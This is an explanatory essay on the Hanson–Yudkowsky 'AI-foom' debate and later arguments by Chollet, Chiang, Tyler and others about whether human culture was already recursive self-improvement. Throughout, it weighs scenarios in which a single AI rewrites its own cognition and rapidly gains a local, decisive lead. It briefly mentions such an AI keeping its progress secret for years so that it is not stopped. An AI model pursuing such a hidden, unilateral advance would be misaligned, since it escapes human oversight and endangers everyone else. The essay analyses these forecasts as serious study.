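# Was human culture already recursive self-improvement? The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and later arguments

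## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, also called the AI-foom debate, is a long argument about how suddenly machine intelligence might overtake human intelligence and how much of the world would share in the change. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. In 2008 they shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued in June and then at far greater length in November and December.

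Much of the argument was about history. People have invented language, writing, science and better ways of organising inventors, and each of these made later inventions easier. If this already counts as intelligence improving its own ability to improve, then a self-improving AI may continue a familiar pattern. Yudkowsky thought it would be unprecedented.

### The course of the exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an ebook of more than 700 pages, collects most of the material. The June round was short. Hanson had treated economic history as a series of steady growth rates separated by rare jumps, and used the earlier jumps to guess at the next one. On 23 June Yudkowsky objected that this was the wrong graph to draw, because it plotted the products of minds against time and left out any change in the minds themselves. Hanson replied the same day.

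In November Hanson opened with a parable about UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another. It will keep the gains to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson asked why anyone should worry about a small team's AI if nobody should have worried about Engelbart taking over the world.

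Carl Shulman and James Miller added guest posts, and the exchange continued into mid-December. On 29 June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky met for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate. Afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, with many more people undecided. Hanson made little of the win, since contrarians usually gain votes at such events.

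The ebook adds a transcript of that evening, a technical report by Yudkowsky and a summary by Kaj Sotala. Sotala had circulated a draft in November 2012, according to the chronology on LessWrong, the forum to which Yudkowsky had moved his writing. Hanson returned to the subject in another post in 2014.

In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson said he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected it to come first through emulation, or software copies of scanned human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write it directly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-written program would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at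 less than 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent. That guess may be low, since two weeks later Yudkowsky called such an event "likely". Many readers did not share their premise that superintelligence was worth taking seriously. A blogger at Econlib (2013), announcing the ebook, agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual and decentralised but was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all.

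### Fast, and local

The debate builds on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument doesn't establish how long each round of improvement would take, or whether one machine or a whole industry would carry it out.

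Yudkowsky forecast a fast and local rise in an AI's ability, which he called "foom." "Fast" meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. "Local" meant that the rise would happen in one system, which would become far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

Yudkowsky insisted less on speed than on the lead staying in one place. He wrote in December that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument, because human timescales are a poor measure for computers. A two-gigahertz processor can do about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, so the whole range from "absurdly fast" to "reassuringly slow" covers only about four factors of ten. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that people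 have kept secrets for two years before. Speed therefore matters partly because it affects whether the lead can stay in one place.

Yudkowsky observed that most critics disputed "fast", whereas Hanson disputed "local". Extrapolating from past jumps in growth, Hanson expected the next one to take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to month. But he doubted that a tiny part of the world would outgrow all the rest. At Jane Street this scenario was called "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase Yudkowsky had happily borrowed. Hanson said that there was a chance of it, that somebody should work on that possibility, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

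They also measured the leap differently. Hanson counted total capacity to get things done, something like economic output, and reckoned that the basement machine would have to grow by more than twenty factors of ten, or about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky did not accept this calculation. He pictured programmers working for some years to bring the AI to a critical point. It would then grow by two to six factors of ten before it could build molecular-scale machinery, and grow further after that. This is a less extreme claim than the one Hanson was attacking, though the AI would still end up far ahead of everyone else.

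### A chair, a saw and a school

During the November round, Hanson asked for the reasoning behind the forecast, got no answer, and wrote out a version himself. In his version, a machine can rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself grows faster as it gets smarter, and also grows faster the more of its own parts it can usefully change. The faster grower eventually wins, however far behind it starts. Yudkowsky replied with a hurried sketch of his own, which depended entirely on improvements that make the improver more efficient. Hanson saw immediately that the argument now depended on which innovations counted as "object" and which as "meta".

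A carpenter might make a chair, then a better saw, then a better way to train carpenters. The chair is at the object level because it is what the work produces or improves. The training is at the meta level, the process that does the improving, because it changes how carpenters become good at finding better ways to work. These levels are roles, and the saw can play both, since the workshop produces it and then uses it, perhaps even to make the next saw.

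Suppose the workshop makes ten chairs a week. A saw that speeds up the whole job by a fifth raises output to twelve, where it stays until somebody has another idea. Better training might instead raise the rate at which output grows, by producing carpenters who think of new saws more often. If growth rose from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, output would double in about thirty-five years instead of seventy. Hanson pointed out that economists who study growth have long paid close attention to which changes affect the growth rate and which do not, and he suspected that Yudkowsky's distinction was similar to theirs but untested.

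The same thing on a world scale is called a "growth mode", a long period in which the human economy grew at a roughly steady exponential rate. If the new training spread everywhere and the higher rate lasted, a new growth mode would have begun. Hanson's human examples are the eras of hunting, farming and industry.

Recursive self-improvement, in its broad sense, is a process in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. The training scheme seems to qualify if we treat the carpentry trade as the system. Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly to mean "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", the procedures it uses to think and learn. Training doesn't do this to carpenters, because apprentices start and finish with the same kind of brain their teachers had.

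The two senses are easy to confuse. LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement starts with the broad sense, the ability to improve one's own ability to make self-improvements. It later says that human progress so far "is a type of self-improvement, but it is not recursive", because people still have the brains of fifty thousand years ago. That conclusion follows only from the narrow sense. To reach it under the broad sense, one would have to show that neither writing nor the scientific method ever made people better at finding the next improvement, which is hard to believe and which Yudkowsky did not believe.

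### Why the past came into it

Nobody in 2008 could observe an AI rapidly improving itself, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had to reason from something else, and they chose different starting points. Hanson wanted concepts that researchers had already tried out on many cases, so he drew on the study of economic growth. Past jumps in the growth rate gave him what he later called a useful, if weak, starting estimate. Such jumps are very rare, the gains from them have spread more and more equally, and they seem to come from better ways of sharing innovations. This pattern doesn't support the idea that a small AI project in a basement could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

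Yudkowsky thought the method failed when the causes of a trend changed. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips, which was produced by engineers thinking at the speed of human neurons. If minds running a million times faster did the work, he saw no reason to expect the doubling time to stay the same. He argued that "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not," because past progress came from roughly constant brains using a growing stock of knowledge.

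Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the old loops and the new one are of the same kind. If they are, past growth is a guide to AI, and a forecast that departs wildly from it needs strong reasons. Otherwise, the growth record is much weaker evidence, and forecasters have to argue from how minds work.

Neither answer settles the debate, though. Yudkowsky also drew on the past, but he compared a self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, while Hanson looked to farming and industry. In a February 2013 post, Hanson granted that an ability to redesign one's own mind would be a new factor in the world. But he argued that dozens of factors in growth have come and gone over the last few million years, and the overall growth rate leapt and stayed up only three times. One more new factor is therefore unlikely to cause a fourth leap, unless there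 is a particular reason to think it unusually potent. Hanson could make this argument without claiming that culture and self-rewriting code are the same thing.

### Four questions in one

"Was culture already recursive self-improvement?" runs together several questions, and the two men disagreed about only some of them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that culture contains feedback loops. Hanson's UberTool post describes tools that help make other tools, in loops that lead back to the first. Yudkowsky wrote that "science feeds on science", with each discovery opening the way to more.

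Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much it matters whether self-improvement changes the faculty that learns and invents. Training changes what a carpenter knows and how she works, but not that faculty. Yudkowsky, who divided a mind into five levels, thought this distinction was decisive. Hanson asked him why "recursive" should apply only to changes in mental architecture, when every addition to the list of things people can usefully change creates more ways to grow everything else. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that one must first admit that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code are different things before one can argue about whether they would behave alike. This reply justifies drawing the distinction but leaves open how much it matters.

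How strongly a loop compounds is a separate question. Each saw may make the next a little easier to invent, but progress in the trade can still slow as the easy improvements run out. Hanson made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's mathematics. He argued that if you pick two things that speed each other up and leave out everything that slows them down, the equations will go to infinity. Yudkowsky expected that once the improver itself joined the loop, growth would either peter out or explode, and that smooth growth between the two would require a very exact law of diminishing returns. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about how deeply the loop reaches into the improver and still agree with Hanson about how strongly it compounds.

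The argument also depends on whether the thing improving is a society or a single program. In a society, a trade keeps improving after any one carpenter dies, and improvements tend to spread. Neighbours copy a new saw and the inventor's lead shrinks, which is why Hanson saw farming and industry as poor models for a takeover by one party. A single program's improvements may stay within it. Yudkowsky argued that a mind can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to a mind written in different code. The choice of unit therefore affects whether the gains would be "local". Someone can believe that humanity has been improving itself recursively for fifty thousand years without seeing that as support for Yudkowsky's forecast about a machine in a basement, since what improved was never a single mind. Yudkowsky could likewise have accepted that societies improve themselves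 recursively and kept his forecast.

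## Why say that humanity was already improving itself recursively?

In a November 2008 comment, Hanson objected to the narrow use of "recursive". He was replying to a post in which Yudkowsky had listed recursion among the reasons to expect a self-improving mind to advance in jumps. Hanson argued that each generation inherits much that it has no useful way to change on purpose, and that many important innovations turn some of this inheritance into something people can deliberately develop. Farming, for example, let people choose which seeds to sow, whereas foragers had mostly taken plants as they found them. On this account, an AI that could redesign its own thinking would make minds another thing that can be deliberately developed.

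He added in brackets that the growth rate had very rarely changed. So he wanted to call a great many innovations recursive, but doubted that most of them had made the world grow faster. On this view, a real recursive loop can simply sustain the existing growth rate.

Kaj Sotala's summary in the debate ebook collects Hanson's examples. A larger population has more potential inventors. Cheaper transport lets industries serve larger regions and benefit from larger-scale production. Tougher equipment opens more land to farming and mining, and cheaper information storage lets firms study, track and reward more of what they do. Each of these changes could feed back on itself. For example, more people produce more inventions, some of which improve farming, which feeds more people. None of these loops has ever led to one party taking over the world.

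Yudkowsky accepted that such loops existed and were strong. He described them with k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. A run of improvements keeps growing if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Yudkowsky wrote that human knowledge had fed on itself with k above 1 while people's brains stayed roughly constant. He thought that rewriting the brain's own algorithms would create an importantly different type of loop, and that extrapolating from the old loops to this one was like extrapolating a bird's flight to outside the atmosphere. Hanson thought that almost anything new can be described either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features one emphasises. He cared about which description was more useful for prediction.

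Yudkowsky also suspected that some people applied the term to humanity because it sounded flattering. Perhaps some did, but this doesn't answer Hanson, whose examples include cheaper transport and tougher equipment.

### People and their machines

Tim Tyler, a programmer who debated Yudkowsky in the blog's comments, went further than Hanson in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that far surpasses every human. Tyler disagreed, and argued that it needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and that people and their machines together are already such a system.

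In a video synopsis of the essay, Tyler defines intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into actions that achieve goals with limited resources, and an explosion as exponential growth caused by a chain reaction. Neither definition requires the intelligence to be in a single brain or computer, so both can apply to humanity as a whole.

Tyler's best evidence came from programming, his own trade. He had started out writing machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, most of which went to the screen. Later programmers could write in high-level languages and leave the translation to a program. Other programs took over the work of managing memory, finding errors, running tests and reorganising code. Programmers used some of the time this saved to write better tools. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler expected the human share of the work to shrink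 gradually, with machines writing more of the code and people reviewing it less often.

This gave Tyler an answer to Yudkowsky's point that human brains have stayed the same. Networks of people and machines design today's computers, and both the machines and the networks are improving even if the people are not. Measuring only the brains therefore leaves out the parts that change. Yudkowsky would have asked how much of the improvement goes back into making still better tools. He thought that very little of the gain from office computers was used this way. Compilers and chip-design software, the examples Tyler relied on, contribute much more to making better tools.

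Tyler's second argument was about brains themselves. He told Yudkowsky in 2008 that brains had been shaping later brains for millions of years, because our ancestors used their intelligence to choose mates. Yudkowsky thought this was silly. He imagined a cavewoman falling in love with a man because she foresaw that his slightly mutated visual cortex, useless in itself, would make useful mutations possible later. Real mate choice involves no such foresight. It changes which traits succeed, but the mutations are still random. Tyler himself said that intelligent design would be new, since until then there had been little more than intelligent selection. So brains did affect how later brains evolved, but nobody was trying to design better ones.

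Tyler traced the process back to the first animal brains. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems have needed roughly fifteen million years for each doubling in size since the Cambrian explosion, some 550 million years ago, whereas the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Tyler treated both as parts of one continuing explosion. But on Moravec's figures the later doubling is about ten million times faster, so even if Tyler was right that the process never stopped, its history is a poor guide to how fast the next part will go.

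### From "a loop exists" to "the same kind of loop"

The case for calling human history recursive, and for drawing comfort from it, can be set out in six steps:

1. A system improves itself recursively if its improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements.
2. A society, together with its tools and records, is a system.
3. Writing, science and computers improved human societies and made them better at finding further improvements.
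4. So human society has been improving itself recursively for a long time.
5. A self-improving AI would be another case of the same process.
6. So its progress should resemble past progress, which was fairly gradual and which many people shared.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to reject, and step 4 follows from them. Step 5 is also true if "the same process" means only what step 1 says. Step 6 is the problem because it depends on a much stronger sense of "the same process", in which whatever kept past progress gradual and shared would also keep an AI's progress gradual and shared.

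Several things may have restrained culture's self-improvement. It takes about two decades to raise and train an inventor, who then has to pass on what she knows through speech and writing. Her neighbours can copy what she makes. A forecaster who relies on step 6 has to show that these restraints would also apply to an AI, or that others would take their place, and pointing out that culture contains a loop doesn't show either. Hanson tried to meet this requirement when he argued about how innovations spread.

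The choice of definition can make the gap hard to see. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) told researchers that an intelligence explosion meant AI quickly developing more advanced AI, which would then develop still more advanced AI even faster. Nothing before computers could meet that definition, whereas by Tyler's the explosion began with the first brains. We can't tell from either definition whether step 6 is true.

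Wording that sounds precise can also fit both sides of the debate. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote that a self-improving machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving." Tyler could have said the same about a team that writes a better compiler, since he counted the compiler as part of the intelligence.

### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

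In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own institute, MIRI.

Chollet argued that our ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing AI, resides mostly in shared tools and not in our biological brains. "The recursive loop has been in action for a long time", he wrote, and better brains would not change it qualitatively. He goes from step 4 to step 6 in that one sentence. Yudkowsky called this pattern of argument "precedented, therefore harmless". He compared it to arguing that society could cope with a supernova because it has coped with thermonuclear weapons, which also release heat by fusing light elements. The comparison shows that the inference is invalid,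 but not that a self-improving AI would be more like the supernova than the bomb.

Chollet also gave everyday examples of recursive self-improvement. Good manufacturing robots help make better ones, a large empire has more military power with which to expand, and money makes money. Yudkowsky agreed that such examples are everywhere if the term covers any positive feedback loop. But he pointed out that a fission bomb is also a positive feedback loop, in which neutrons release more neutrons, and it runs far faster than human thought. I think this is his most useful reply, because it shows that calling something a loop leaves out how fast it runs.

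Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster than normal. They have computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments, and they have to run smaller AI experiments to get results sooner. He guessed that the field might still advance fifty times faster. Any figure well above one would contradict Chollet's claim, but a fiftyfold speedup would also partly support him, because other bottlenecks would have eliminated 95 percent of the extra speed.

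Those other bottlenecks were central to Chollet's case, because he argued that when one part of a system improves, the remaining parts start to hold it back. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes a similar point using a bottle, whose narrow neck limits how fast the liquid can leave. Yudkowsky replied that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. This is a good reason to think that bottlenecks need not stop growth, but the economy had centuries and millions of people to get around them. An AI whose capabilities rose in weeks would have to get around its own bottlenecks far more quickly and mostly alone.

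They disagreed most sharply about whether past progress had been linear. Chollet thought that civilisation's self-improvement had produced only linear progress. He argued that physics, for example, had advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. He did not accept the growing number of published papers as evidence against this. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that the number of papers reflects how many people work in science, so it measures the resources science consumes. Yudkowsky answered that a graph of world economic output refutes the linear claim on almost any timescale. But he broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had not accelerated, and he blamed bureaucracy for this.

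Both could be right, because economic output and scientific discovery can grow at different rates. In 2008 Yudkowsky had backed away from calling the growth of knowledge exponential. He could believe that humanity had produced more goods since 1938 than in all earlier history, but he was not sure it made sense to say the same was true of knowledge. If discovery has been roughly linear while the number of scientists has multiplied, the average scientist now adds less, despite having better tools. The feedback loop would still exist, but the growing difficulty of the work would have offset its gains.

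Chollet argued that one reason research gets harder is that, as knowledge expands, training takes longer and each researcher's field gets narrower. Yudkowsky pointed out that every new human has to start from scratch, whereas the knowledge in software can be copied. An opponent of step 6 needs to identify a restraint on past progress that might not apply to an AI, and Yudkowsky did so here. Copying wouldn't remove every difficulty, since an AI that has read everything may still have to run slow experiments.

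Tyler, Chollet and Hanson all thought the self-improvement loop was old, but they described its past differently. Tyler saw exponential growth, Chollet saw linear growth, and Hanson saw long periods of steady exponential growth with rare jumps between them. Yudkowsky expected even Hanson to object to Chollet's linear account. So a reader who accepts that humanity has been improving itself recursively still doesn't know which of these three growth patterns to project forward.

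### Is the improver a person or a society?

Chollet also argued that no individual can build an AI greater than a human mind, and that if civilisation manages it, it will take countless people a long time. He saw no reason why a single AI should do any better. Yudkowsky replied that this seems to assume that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go programs were already counterexamples to that as a general rule. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed the whole human tradition in three days. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one. Most of what matters in AI research can't be scored so easily. Chollet could therefore have defended a narrower rule, but he would have had to explain why AI design falls under it.

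The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes his target as the idea that programs might endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang argued that recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation as a whole and not to individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, mostly accepts this claim but argues that a different assumption undermines Chiang's conclusion.

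Chiang's interest in writing helps explain the claim. The University of Toronto's *A possible future for expanding cognition* reports a lecture in which he discussed how oral and literate cultures differ and the idea that programming languages are "tools for thinking". A person who inherits such tools can work out things that an equally clever ancestor could not, and then add to the tools. A civilisation repeats this loop many more times than any one person does.

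Yudkowsky could agree with nearly all of this. He also thought that people have not rewritten their own minds. But they have had no practical way to read or edit their own brains, so we can infer little from their failure about a program that can inspect and change its own code.

The same difficulty affects a more recent version of the social argument. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) applies the term "intelligence explosion" to several past events. It argues that each was the appearance of a new social unit that could think, "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware". Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then put some of this social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts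 did not understand the accounts' role in the wider economy, and the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from large numbers of people and AI agents working together, and think the picture of one mind rising above everyone else is almost certainly wrong.

One of Evans and colleagues' examples fits their argument badly. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and they cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. But that hypothesis links larger groups to a larger neocortex, so the hardware changed in this case. Their later examples fit much better. They and Yudkowsky agree that in those cases brains stayed much the same while societies became far more capable. Evans and colleagues conclude that we should look to organisation for the next gain. Yudkowsky would say that people could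 change only their organisation, so we can't learn from history how much they would have gained by changing the hardware.

Evans and colleagues also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce something like a debate between different points of view. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common. This supports the idea that good reasoning has a social form. But the debate takes place inside one model, so it gives no reason to expect that many separate parties would share the benefits.

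Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that groups are a poor substitute for a better mind. He wrote that a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field can't connect the papers' contents as directly as one scientist who has read them all. They have to communicate in words, which carry far less information than passes between the parts of a single brain. Similarly, four chimpanzees together can't match one human's intelligence, although their combined brains are about as large as a human's.

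He later added the example of a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, with four chess masters leading them. The game shows that adding people can help surprisingly little, at least when everyone works on the same move. It is weaker evidence about science or industry, where people divide the work and build on one another's results. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players, so both sides were using what society knew about chess, in different ways.

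The distinction between person and society may matter less for AI than it did for humans. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and then combine the results. Such a group is organised like a society, but one company could own all of it and run it on its own computers. Yudkowsky told Chollet that whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one makes little practical difference, provided that it pursues goals coherently as seen from outside. If he is right, the next intelligence explosion could come from a society of agents and still be local in its effects. Evans and colleagues expect something more like a city, with many independent parties and institutions that check one another. Whether that happens depends on who controls the agents and how easily improvements spread between them, neither of which follows from intelligence being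 social.

### A foom from the chimpanzees' point of view

Yudkowsky conceded that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere. His dialogue *Surprised by Brains* imagines two observers arguing over whether brains will ever outdo natural selection. The sceptic thinks brains may be good only for chipping handaxes quickly and expects diminishing returns. The believer points out that brains keep getting larger, and turns out to be right. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to achieve anything, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

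Human progress doesn't seem absurdly fast to humans because they live at the same pace. To other animals it was fast and local, since one species made nearly all the gains and chimpanzees got no share in farming or writing. People who say that humanity is already in a foom usually mean to reassure, but the precedent is alarming for anyone in the chimpanzees' position. The precedent is inexact because chimpanzees couldn't study and copy human inventions, while people could copy at least some of what an AI invented. Hanson expects the gains to be shared, which depends on how much people could copy and how soon.

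## What did Yudkowsky think culture had left unchanged?

In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that Hanson applied the word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, and that this "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there." Using one word for all four amounts to predicting that they will behave alike. Yudkowsky wanted forecasts about AI to rest on causes. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, but someone who knew how it acts on nerves and muscles could predict this without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky's causal account starts from a part of the inventing process that he thought no invention had yet altered.

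### An interpreter in the background

The debate began in June with the post "Optimization and the Singularity", retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* in the ebook. The post treats natural selection and human thought as optimisation processes, meaning processes that reliably find rare, good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Jumbling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce anything that rolls, so a process that regularly produces cars must be doing a lot of optimisation.

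Before humans, natural selection produced designs such as butterflies and cats by a procedure that was roughly to mutate, reproduce and select. A cat is far more complicated than this procedure. Each new adaptation also makes others possible, but cats do nothing to change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky therefore called natural selection a "protected interpreter". In programming, an interpreter is a program that runs other programs, which normally can't rewrite it. Similarly, a protected level is a part of the improving process that its own products don't alter.

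Sex was one of a few exceptions, because it added recombination and mating to the cycle and so changed selection itself. Yudkowsky thought such events were so rare and powerful that biologists organise histories of life around them.

He saw the same pattern in human history, which he compared to a search that leaps from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, and the search speeds up, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs." Similarly, one discovery leads to another, but people make all of them with brains that have the same main parts as the first farmers' brains.

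Writing and science teach people how to think, and Yudkowsky granted that they had shaped the course of history, but he called their effect on the brain "comparatively shallow". He argued that discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not make its discoverer reason that way. No training in rationality can turn an arbitrary adult into Einstein, and telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little.

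The Einstein and chimpanzee examples both compare different brains with the same culture available to them. They can show that brains matter a great deal, but not that culture matters less than brains do. Einstein also needed the physics that earlier people had worked out, and a chimpanzee's failure to use the scientific method doesn't show how far a human could get without it.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would break the pattern. The machine code and the laws of physics would still be fixed, at least at first, but the AI could change every part of itself that searched for better designs. Hanson objected that the ability to change one's own meta level does not necessarily bring the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point, saying he expected a weak AI to get no further than a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own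 brain.

Yudkowsky also allowed for changes that affect the protected level only slightly. If the next great invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the world economy would start to double every seven years or so, because the basic structure would still be in place. He objected to predicting the same one-month doubling time for both these drugs and a self-improving superintelligence. His forecast depended on how much a change altered the improver.

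### A bridge on five levels

In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky replaced the two levels with five, whose boundaries he called "semi-arbitrary". He used a bridge as his example of the final product, and the table gives the rest of the example.

| Level | What it covers | In building a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection, which produced the engineer's brain |
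| Cognitive | The algorithms that do the mind's thinking and learning | The neural circuitry with which she reads a drawing, remembers a formula and imagines a load |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find knowledge | The scientific method, including the practice of loading steel samples until they break |
| Knowledge | Knowledge about the world | How gravity works and how much weight steel can support |
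| Object | The particular problem | This bridge, across this river |

The label "metacognitive" is confusing because psychologists use it for thinking about one's own thinking, most of which would count as metaknowledge in Yudkowsky's scheme.

Suppose the bridge falls down. The engineers may design a stronger one, which is a change at the object level. They may find out that the steel becomes brittle in cold weather, which adds to their knowledge. Or they may adopt a better way of testing materials, which is metaknowledge and will also help people who build ships and aircraft. But whatever the engineers learn, their brains will go on forming memories in the same way as before.

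Yudkowsky had first listed the levels a week earlier, describing them as a tree of causes in which changes nearer the root have greater effects. He thought culture had transformed the lower three levels and barely changed the upper two. He knew of the economist Gregory Clark's suggestion that some populations evolved more patience and more industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Even if that were true, he thought it would amount to adjusting a few settings, nothing like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

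Yudkowsky thought people underrate the cognitive level because they can't observe it in themselves. An engineer can explain what she knows about steel and how she tests it, but not how her hippocampus, a part of the brain that handles memory, stores what she learns, or what difference it would make if it worked slightly better. So she credits her success to her knowledge and methods. He added that when programmers typed human knowledge into early AI systems without the algorithms to use it, they got "only a tape recorder playing back human words."

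### Improving the memory you think with

Yudkowsky then imagined giving an AI the task of writing a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary object-level problem, like writing a chess program, and the AI works on it with its existing knowledge, metaknowledge and cognitive algorithms. But the AI's own memory runs on X. If it finds a better algorithm, X+1, it can install X+1 in itself. It will then do all its thinking with the new memory, including its thinking about how to improve memory further.

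Here the object level and the metacognitive level become one. The AI's solution to a particular problem is also a step in building its mind, a job that natural selection did for humans and that programmers had done for the AI until then. This combined process changes the cognitive level, which stays distinct.

A neuroscientist who discovered a better way to store memories could publish it, but her own brain would go on using the old one. She might get part of the benefit by keeping better notes for her next project. But her notes can't change which old memories come to mind when she meets a new problem, except by reminding her of something she wrote down. The AI's new algorithm could change what the AI remembers whenever it thinks.

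Some people said that humanity was already improving itself, or was already in a foom. Yudkowsky replied that inventing science "is not rewriting your neural circuitry."

Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked in the comments what "better" meant in the memory example. A new algorithm might store memories better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers more slowly. He added that he did not expect to be able to improve many standard algorithms significantly. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and which other tasks depended on it, so it could weigh these trade-offs. If an AI lacked that understanding, he said, human programmers would probably still be doing most of the work. Another commenter doubted that anyone could replace part of a complex running program without breaking it, but others pointed out that telephone switches and network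 routers already allow this. Yudkowsky agreed that a badly written AI might be too tangled to improve itself.

The example is also more modest than the self-improver in the June post. Replacing X would merge the levels only for memory and leave the rest of the AI unchanged, including whatever it used to judge that X+1 was better. Yudkowsky expected the largest jump to come later, when the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite both its own code and the standard textbook on the subject.

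One commenter asked whether a human who modified the genes that control brain-building would count as recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, because people know so little about how genes affect brains, the brain is a messy starting point, and each round takes eighteen years. A generation with an average IQ of 140 would have a huge effect on society, but he said it would not be the kind of feedback loop he meant. Since this sort of genetic engineering would reach the cognitive level, reaching that level can't be all he had in mind. The improver also has to understand what it is changing and be able to make another change soon.

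### Which part of the brain stays constant?

Taken literally, the remark about neural circuitry is wrong. A commenter called Pearson pointed out that people grow new cells in the hippocampus throughout their lives, and that the brain areas devoted to the fingers expand in blind people who read braille. Pearson also argued that all knowledge must be some kind of wiring in the brain, and that anyone who learns science has therefore changed her circuitry.

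Yudkowsky replied that by "constant brains" he meant brains with constant learning algorithms, such as a fixed way of rewiring in response to rewards. He did not mean that the connections between neurons stay the same. On this reading, learning braille changes the brain a great deal, but through a learning method it already had.

Pearson still objected that nobody knew how deep the brain's capacity for adaptation went, so it was premature to assume that a fixed learning algorithm lay underneath. Pearson added that evolution works without one, since how genes pass between organisms, for example, can change. This is a fair objection. Yudkowsky's clarification makes his claim more precise but also harder to check. Anatomists can see that a modern brain has the same parts as an ancient one, but the claim is now about how brains learn, which upbringing and schooling might conceivably affect.

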